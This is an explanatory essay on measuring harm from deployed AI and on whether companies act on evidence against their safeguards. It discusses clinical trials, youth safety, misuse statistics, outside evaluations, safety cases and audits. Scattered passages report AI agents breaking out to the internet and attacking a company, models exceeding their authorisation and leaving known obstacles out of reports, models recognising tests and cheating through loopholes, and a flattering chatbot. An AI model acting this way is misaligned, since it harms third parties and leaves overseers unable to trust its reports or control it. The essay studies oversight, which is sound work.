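A crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report, but when someone gets ill after following bad medical advice, there may be no record of the cause. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) point out that the US has no standard, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures. They work with an organisation that wants to certify AI systems, so they have an interest in finding gaps, but this one is easy to confirm.

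Developers know how many conversations their chatbots have, but that total is a poor measure of exposure. A deployer studying wrong doses needs to know how many people asked about doses, and how many of them asked about a child's dose.

The human baseline is even harder to establish. A person who asks a chatbot about chest pain might otherwise have called a doctor, searched the internet or done nothing. The chatbot could be much worse than the doctor but much better than doing nothing, so its effect on health depends on how many people would have done each.

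Software firms that use coding agents may have the best chance of meeting these conditions. Many already record service failures and the changes that caused them, whoever wrote the code. If 1 change in 200 causes a failure, a firm would need about 9,400 changes per group to detect a safeguard that halves that rate. A large firm might make that many in a few weeks.

### Clinical AI

Hospitals already record deaths, diagnoses and readmissions, so they can check a supplier's claims against their own patients. One well-known check tested a model from Epic, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported a probability of 0.76 to 0.83 that the model would rank a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Random ranking would give 0.5.

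*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre and found an area under the curve of 0.63. At the study's alert threshold, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. About 12% of the alerts would have been correct.

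A hospital that relied on Epic's figures would have expected a much better tool. But Wong and colleagues measured the model's accuracy rather than its effect on patients, and an inaccurate tool can still save lives if it catches patients whom doctors would miss. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of the sepsis cases. Researchers would have to study patient outcomes to learn whether such alerts help, because that depends on whether doctors act on them and what they neglect while answering false ones.

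*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin et al., 2024) reports such a study from Taiwan. An AI model read the heart tracings of 15,965 patients and estimated their risk of dying. Doctors received warnings about high-risk patients in only one of two randomly assigned groups. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the group with warnings died, compared with 4.3% in the other.

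The researchers counted deaths, so the result doesn't depend on anyone judging whether the AI helped. It also covers everything from the alert to the doctor's response, and high-risk patients in the group with warnings received more intensive care. But the evidence is less firm than the headline figure suggests, because the confidence interval for the reduction in the risk of death ran from 1% to 30%. By the formula, reliably detecting a difference of this size takes about 12,600 patients per group, and the trial had about 8,000. A second trial of the same size could easily fail to detect a benefit even if the warnings work.

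The trial was possible because about 4 in every 100 patients died. A hospital testing whether a filter prevents fatal errors by its note-taking assistant would be looking for a much rarer event, and would probably have to pool data with many other hospitals.

### Young and distressed users

Much less is known about what happens to young people who use chatbots. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reviewed 100 studies of people under 18 and AI. For most of the risks, researchers had only proposed protections. They had built few and evaluated fewer, and the evaluations often measured technical performance instead of protection from harm. The review covered computing conferences, so it would have missed a trial published in a medical journal.

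Saha and colleagues also cite tests in which companion chatbots, designed to act as friends or partners, responded inappropriately to nearly 80% of simulated teenage crises. These results are a good reason to worry about the products, but they don't show how many teenagers were harmed.

Lawsuits provide details of individual cases. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts. A court can examine the conversations and decide what part they played in his death, but it can't determine from one case how often such conversations end in a death or prevent one.

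If a chatbot has enough users, some will die by suicide after talking to it even if it has no effect on their risk. The world's suicide rate is roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had the same rate, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT raised or lowered that rate by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 720 deaths a year, and nobody could detect either effect by counting lawsuits or news stories.

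OpenAI probably has enough users to test whether a different way of responding prevents suicides. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people whose conversations show signs of suicidal planning die by suicide within a year, and a better way of responding would prevent a tenth of those deaths. OpenAI would need about 1.5 million such people in each group to detect the difference. It estimates that more than a million people have such conversations every week, though many are probably the same people each week. It could ethically compare two versions that clinicians consider equally good. It could also use smaller groups if it measured hospital treatment for self-harm, which is more common than suicide.

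OpenAI has the conversations but not the records of deaths and injuries, which coroners, hospitals and government registers hold. Follow-up surveys can't replace those records, because people who have died can't answer and people in crisis may be less likely to. Medical researchers often deal with a similar problem by having a trusted body join two sets of records and release only totals. This could work here too, but users would have to trust that body with some of the most private conversations they have ever had, and requiring their consent might exclude many of those at greatest risk.

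### Natural experiments

When a deployer can't or won't run an experiment, a change made for other reasons can sometimes serve as a natural experiment. In November 2025, Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and companions, barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations. Researchers could compare users a few months under 18, who lost access, with users a few months over 18, who kept it.

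Other things change at 18 too, such as leaving school, so they should also compare the same ages in the year before the ban. If 18-year-olds already had more hospital visits than 17-year-olds, only a change in that gap would be evidence about the ban. They would also have to allow for teenagers who lied about their age or moved to another chatbot.

To do this well, researchers need to know who used the product. Suppose 5% of 17-year-olds use a chatbot, 1 in 500 of all 17-year-olds is treated for self-harm each year, and a ban halves the rate among the chatbot's users. If researchers know who the users were, they need about 23,500 users on each side of the cut-off. If they have only hospital totals for everyone of that age, they have to detect a 2.5% drop in the overall rate. That requires about 12 million people on each side, nearly three times the number of 17-year-olds in the United States.

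National age limits affect more people. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that Australia has barred under-16s from social media and that the UK has followed. If a country did the same for companion chatbots, researchers could compare it with a country that didn't. Suppose self-harm admissions fell from 200 to 180 per 100,000 teenagers in the first country, and from 190 to 185 in the second. The estimated effect of the limit would be the difference between the two falls, or 15 fewer admissions per 100,000. This assumes that the two countries would otherwise have followed the same trend, which researchers can partly check by comparing admissions in earlier years.

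Such a comparison would measure the ban's net effect, which could be close to zero if some teenagers were better off without the chatbot and others lost the only thing they felt able to talk to. Researchers would need separate results for isolated or previously suicidal teenagers to detect such a split.

A sudden withdrawal of a feature can also work as a natural experiment, but only if the feature was in use for long enough. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o after only about four days. At the rates above, about 800 of 800 million users would die by suicide in four days even without the feature, and that number would typically vary by about 28 from chance alone. A 5% increase, or 40 more deaths, would be hard to distinguish from chance even with perfect records.

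### Misuse

Fraud has better outcome data than most kinds of misuse because victims often tell their banks to try to get their money back. But fraudsters won't disclose how they wrote a fraudulent letter or whether it worked, so the bank doesn't know whether a chatbot wrote it, and the chatbot's developer doesn't know whether it deceived anyone.

A bank can still measure its own safeguards. If 1 in 1,000 customers loses money to a scam each year, the bank needs about 47,000 customers per group to test a warning that might halve that rate. It doesn't need to know which scams involved AI. This is easier than testing a developer's filter, because the customers the bank assigns to each group are the ones who might lose money.

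A developer could learn something similar with the banks' help. Suppose banks collect 10,000 scam letters that cost customers money, and the developer finds that 200 of them closely match text its chatbot wrote. At least 2% of the letters came from its product, and probably more, since fraudsters can edit the text. If the developer then added a filter and only 150 of the next 10,000 letters matched, that would be reasonable evidence that the filter had reduced its product's share. But fraudsters might have written the other 50 without the chatbot. Total losses would be unlikely to show whether they had, because stopping all 200 would reduce the number of successful letters by only 2%, which normal monthly variation could easily hide.

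Cyberattacks are harder to count. Companies often have reasons to keep quiet about a break-in, and even a thorough investigation may not reveal whether the attacker used AI. Insurers may hold the most consistent records of losses, because they see the claims of the companies they cover. But they would need the same kind of help from developers to link a claim to a particular model.

For the gravest misuse, the absence of harm is very weak evidence that the safeguards work. In the invented safety case for an assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm, there were ten attempts a year, each with a 3.5% chance of success if the assistant was unprotected and 0.7% if it was protected. The chance of a year with no successful attempt would then be about 70% without the safeguards and 93% with them. Someone who began the year thinking the safeguards were equally likely to work this well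 or to be useless should, after a year with no successful attempt, be only about 57% sure that they work.

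## How organisations respond to evidence against their safeguards

Evidence that a safeguard is failing protects nobody until someone acts on it. Suppose a pharmacist reads a sample of the pharmacy chain's logs and finds that the chatbot's filter misses most wrong doses for children. Four more things have to happen before the chain has dealt with the problem:

1. The finding reaches someone with authority. The pharmacist can't withdraw the chatbot herself, so she has to get her finding to a manager who can.
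2. The manager believes it. He may suspect that her sample was unusual, especially if he chose the filter.
3. A decision changes. He may believe her and still leave the chatbot as it is until after Christmas, when the shops are quieter.
4. Someone checks the change. If he buys another filter, it may miss the same doses.

If each of these happens 80% of the time, only 41% of findings lead to a change that somebody has checked.

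OpenAI has had trouble at all four points. In May 2026, the news that its agents had reached the internet didn't get to everyone who needed it. The company had given less weight to testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update than to good A/B results. In June, on-call staff traced an alert to the agents but let the evaluation continue. In July, a repair that the company thought sufficient failed within days.

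### How often companies respond to outside findings

Casper, Singh and colleagues tried to measure how often evidence gets lost, which a few episodes at one company can't show. For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, they collected 449 reports on advanced AI models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They looked for public signs that anyone had responded to the reports.

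| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings in the 449 reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | 211 |
| Findings that met their criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those 179, findings with a specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response | 25 (14%) |
| Of those 179, findings without one | 154 (86%) |

An adverse finding had to come from testing and concern an identifiable model or developer. It also had to describe something that might be a credible hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks, so a company can't easily dismiss it as a concern only outsiders hold. The researchers set the criteria for significant risk in advance.

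A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. General statements about taking safety seriously would not count, nor would unannounced repairs.

The researchers also documented an effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action.

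Casper has also co-written papers arguing that outsiders need more access to AI companies, so he is not neutral in this debate. His definitions are strict but explicit, so a critic can redo the count with looser ones.

### Whether companies act without saying so

Companies may have acted on some of the findings in the 86%. They have reasons to repair a weakness quietly, because an announcement might help attackers who haven't yet found it, or someone who is suing the company. One repair may also deal with several findings, so that the company credits none of them. For a finding published in August 2026, the developer had less than four months to respond before the study appeared.

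The documented share is the product of two unknown numbers:

documented responses = share of findings acted on × share of actions publicly credited to the finding

Companies acted on 14% of the findings if they credit every action, 28% if they credit half, and 70% if they credit one in five. They could have acted on every finding and credited one in seven. The Belfer Center researchers therefore claim only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses.

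Companies do respond to evidence against their safeguards, but a deployer choosing a model can't rely on a repair it doesn't know about. After GAO's covert tests of four chatbots, all four companies said they had strengthened their safeguards. IBTimes UK reports that Google also pointed out that the tests had involved earlier models. A customer can't tell from these statements whether the weaknesses GAO found are still there. Two of the companies also removed parts of the investigators' chat histories, and even GAO could not determine whether this was a safety measure or an error.

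Repeating the original test on a later model would be more informative than looking for announcements. If the weakness is still there, the company either did nothing or tried something that failed. If it has gone, the company may have fixed it in response to the finding, or removed it by accident while changing something else. The result can also depend on how much of the test someone repeats. When FAR.AI tested two versions of Grok, the newer one had improved only in biology.

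The count may also be too generous, because a company gets credit for adding a safeguard in response to a finding whether or not anyone has shown that the safeguard works. Some of the 25 documented responses may have failed at the last of the four steps.

### Decisions that evidence did change

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026 because of what its agents had done. In August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September it paused training of its most capable models again. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by mid-November the company had only recently resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access.

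In late September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal tests had shown that it did not do well enough at what the company called "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The delay of nearly two months was probably expensive, because OpenAI was raising money at the time and its main rival, Anthropic, was preparing to sell shares to the public.

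Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations in July while it searched for break-ins by its own models, and later paused some training. Government testers have prompted smaller changes. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both said that British and American government teams had found weaknesses in their safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent within one business day. Anthropic, which had let the teams test its filters before release, said one of their findings had led it to redesign the filters instead of fixing a single flaw.

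In each of these cases, the evidence came from the company's own tests and records, or from testers it had invited, so it reached people who could act. It consisted of specific things that a model or an attacker had done, which are harder to explain away than a low average score. The company could also act alone, and the action was limited, such as a pause, a delay or a repair, and didn't require giving up a line of business.

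But OpenAI's alert in June 2026 had all of these features too, and the evaluation continued. By the time of the pauses, the agents had attacked another company and the public knew about it. GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests two months later, when OpenAI was under close scrutiny, so it is unclear whether the same results would have stopped a release a year earlier.

The known cases are also subject to selection bias, because a company has every reason to announce that it delayed a model for safety and little reason to announce that it sold one despite a bad test result. They therefore show that evidence can stop a release, even an expensive one, but not how often it does.

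### Checking the replacement

GPT-6.2 Astra gave OpenAI a chance to show that it had fixed the problems with the version it scrapped. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the results from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). On most tests of whether they behave as intended, the new model and its companion, Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. But they were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work.

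That is close to one of the two faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. But the comparison is with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still be better than the unreleased GPT-6.1. A customer would need results for all three models on the same test to know whether the delay had worked.

OpenAI also found that the new models had become worse at resisting attempts to get round their safeguards. In response, it changed which high-risk requests the models refuse and disclosed the change, although Mowshowitz describes the problem as only partly solved. He also quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did, which makes all of these results harder to trust.

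iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan, an AI safety company, measured how often models cheat by exploiting loopholes in a task. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model compared, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate doesn't show that OpenAI fixed the faults that held back GPT-6.1, because an agent can complete a task honestly and still exceed its authority or leave something out of its report.

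### Safety cases and the Nimrod

A company could make its release decisions easier to check by setting out the reasoning in a safety case, with a main claim, smaller claims that together imply it, and evidence for each of those. The pharmacy chain might claim that its chatbot will cause less than one serious overdose a year, on average, and argue for it like this:

- Customers ask about 50,000 doses a year, and tests suggest that 1 answer in 1,000 is dangerous, which makes 50 dangerous answers.
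- Pharmacists at the counter catch nine out of ten, leaving 5.
- One in ten of the remaining errors does serious harm, which makes 0.5 a year.

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up for the Ministry of Defence. Only a few years later, in September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died.

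The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the accident for the British government and published the *Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that the fire had probably started when leaking fuel reached a very hot pipe, and that a competent safety case would have identified the danger in time to prevent the accident. The people who prepared the case had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and the work became a matter of completing documents. BAE Systems left more than 40% of its listed hazards "open", meaning unresolved, and more than 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that the work was finished.

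A safety case that only collects reasons to believe a system is safe is weak evidence, because a team can usually write one for a dangerous system too. If a team has to find ten reasons to believe that an aircraft is safe, it might succeed for 99% of safe aircraft and 95% of dangerous ones. The completed case is then only 1.04 times as likely for a safe aircraft, and a reader who was 50% confident that the aircraft was safe should now be 51% confident. If a skilled team instead spends a month looking for ways the aircraft could catch fire, it might find one in 70% of dangerous aircraft and 10% of safe ones. Finding nothing is then three times as likely for a safe aircraft (90% against 30%), and the same reader should be 75% confident. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has argued that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe rather than that it is safe.

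Defenders of safety cases reply that critics can attack specific claims in a written argument, and that without one, people would still make the same optimistic assumptions but not write them down. A critic of the pharmacy's argument, for example, might point out that customers who order online never meet a pharmacist. If that means pharmacists catch only seven of every ten dangerous answers, 15 get through and the expected number of serious overdoses is 1.5 a year, so the claim fails. In the earlier safety case for an assistant that might help a novice cause large-scale harm, a critic could overturn the conclusion by doubling the assumed number of attempts.

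This reply depends on someone making the attack. The defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser responsible for checking Nimrod's safety case, but Haddon-Cave found that it had supported the case without reading BAE Systems' reports. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and proposed calling them "risk cases" so that people would begin by looking for risks.

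### Who checks the developers' claims

AI developers do most of the checking themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, 68% of which were internal. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and developers fund some of the organisations that help evaluate them. These figures cover only what companies and evaluators disclose. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* argues that inviting outsiders protects against "self-confirmation", the same weakness that ruined the Nimrod case.

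Outsiders can gather facts, for example by trying to break into a company's systems, or judge whether the company's facts support its conclusions. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on an online forum, suggests separating these two jobs. It argues that they probably need very different skills, and that outsiders should generate only a small share of the relevant facts, with companies reporting the rest.

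METR both tests models and reviews developers' own risk assessments. In October 2025, for instance, it reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its models. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. It could make this kind of criticism because Anthropic had written out its case, and readers could see both the argument and an informed objection to it.

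METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies provide access and free use of their models. Of the 15 evaluation reports it lists, it produced 12 in partnership with developers. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese model families that anyone can download. METR can evaluate a company's internal systems only if the company invites it.

Companies can use that power to limit what outsiders learn:

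- They decide whether an evaluation happens. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) explains that companies either volunteer for outside evaluations or commission and pay for them, and control the terms in both cases.
- They decide what evaluators see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for developers calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice.
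- They can influence what evaluators publish. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records one arrangement in which evaluators could publish only after a company review that might lead to redactions.

Some redactions are necessary for security, but if a company can also redact passages because they are embarrassing, readers cannot tell why the company removed a given passage.

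*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, including to internal systems, staff and documents. It describes METR's work in March 2026 as the first such assessment of a leading developer's internal systems. An evaluator who could read OpenAI's internal messages might have learned in May what its leaders did not know in July. But the developer still controls that access. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked them to examine only one week of it. *Key Institutional Considerations* also raises the concern that if embedded evaluation on companies' terms becomes normal, evaluators will answer the developers' questions instead of the public's.

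Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose something closer to a financial audit, with four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they can rule out significant deception by the company. The best current practice reaches only the first level. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second for the leading developers and say the top two are not yet feasible. So no current audit can rule out that a developer has misled its auditors about something important.

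Their rules for auditors would address some of the failings in the Nimrod case. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, disclose financial ties, and wait before moving between audit work and jobs in the industry. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, and could not shop around for a friendly auditor. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when those assumptions stopped being true, since an update can make an audit misleading within days. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would benefit from more demand for audits, but they are also among the people who know best how little access outsiders get.

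### Reasons to act on bad news

Better reviewers mainly affect whether a finding becomes public and whether people believe it. A company may still decide to do nothing, and the usual remedies are meant to make inaction harder or more expensive.

A threshold helps if the company sets it before seeing the results. The pharmacy chain decided in advance to release its chatbot only if fewer than 2% of answers were unsafe. If it had waited, a manager who saw 2.4% could have argued that the questions were unusually hard, or that the limit should be 2.5%. He might have been right, but he would have been less likely to argue this if the result had been 1.6%. For the rule to be useful, the company also has to specify what happens if the chatbot fails and who makes the decision.

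*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the published frameworks of twelve developers and concludes that their commitments are often too vague to predict what a company will decide, or to determine afterwards whether it kept its word. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would score 54%, three times the median. The scores are low partly because the paper compares a young industry with ones that have managed risk for decades. The gap between the median and 54% is harder to excuse, because at least one developer already follows each of those practices.

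The test behind a fixed threshold may be wrong. For example, a developer whose model must refuse at least 99% of harmful requests could meet the threshold by making the model refuse everything. It would be sensible to allow exceptions if someone other than the product team approves each one and publishes the reason.

Legal liability affects whether a developer gains financially from repairing a safeguard. Suppose a developer could repair a filter by delaying a release for a month, at a cost of $10 million, and the repair would prevent $30 million of harm to other people. If the developer expects to pay for a tenth of any harm it causes, the repair saves it only $3 million, so it has a financial reason to release the model without the repair. If it expects to pay for half, the repair saves it $15 million, which is more than the delay costs.

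But liability is weakest for the harms that are hardest to trace, because victims must show what harmed them to win compensation. A hospital that treats an overdose, for example, usually doesn't know that a chatbot was involved. Liability may also discourage a company from investigating, since a record of a known fault could be used against it in court. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, as long as it doesn't leave a gap in liability. They also suggest that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, which would give developers a reason to be audited before anyone is hurt.

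*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) draws on the examples of medicine and aviation, where regulators rely on compulsory reporting and independent review of trials. It describes the comparison as imperfect because AI systems change quickly and people disagree more about what to measure than about whether a patient survived or an aircraft is fit to fly.

For now, the main checks on the largest US developers are their own promises. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House document containing a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR.

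### New York City's hiring law

New York City has required some ordinary deployers to have their software audited since July 2023. Its Local Law 144 covers employers that use software to make, or substantially help make, hiring and promotion decisions. They must commission an independent bias audit of the software every year, publish the results and tell candidates that they use the software, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Employers that break the law can face civil penalties.

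The audit compares how the software treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Suppose the software selects 40% of the men who apply and 24% of the women, so the women's rate is 0.6 times the men's. The law requires the employer to obtain and publish this figure, but National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out that, under the city's guidance, employers don't have to act on it.

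Many employers may not be complying with Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the city had enforced the law during its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city agency handled complaints and how accurately it reviewed compliance. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, the agency had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 potential cases.

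Some of the 17 potential violations may have an innocent explanation, but a regulator relying on its own count would have believed that nearly every company was obeying the law. An employer might also skip the audit because the expected fine is so low. If the fine were $1,000 and the city caught one offender in 17, the expected fine would be about $59, far less than an audit would probably cost.

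The city agency has since responded to the evidence against its own work by promising to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), written for companies in November, describes an agency with a larger budget, more staff and an early focus on decisions made by algorithms. The Comptroller would have to repeat the comparison with a new group of companies to find out whether enforcement of the hiring law has improved.

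State law now gives employers a stronger reason to act on audit findings. In December 2025 New York amended its human rights law to confirm that a practice can be discriminatory in effect even if nobody intended it to be. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 and keeps using the software may be giving a rejected applicant her best evidence. The employer would then have to show that the software is relevant to the job and necessary for the business, and that a less discriminatory method would not work. Skipping the audit offers little protection, because the employer is liable for the software's effect even if it never measured that effect.
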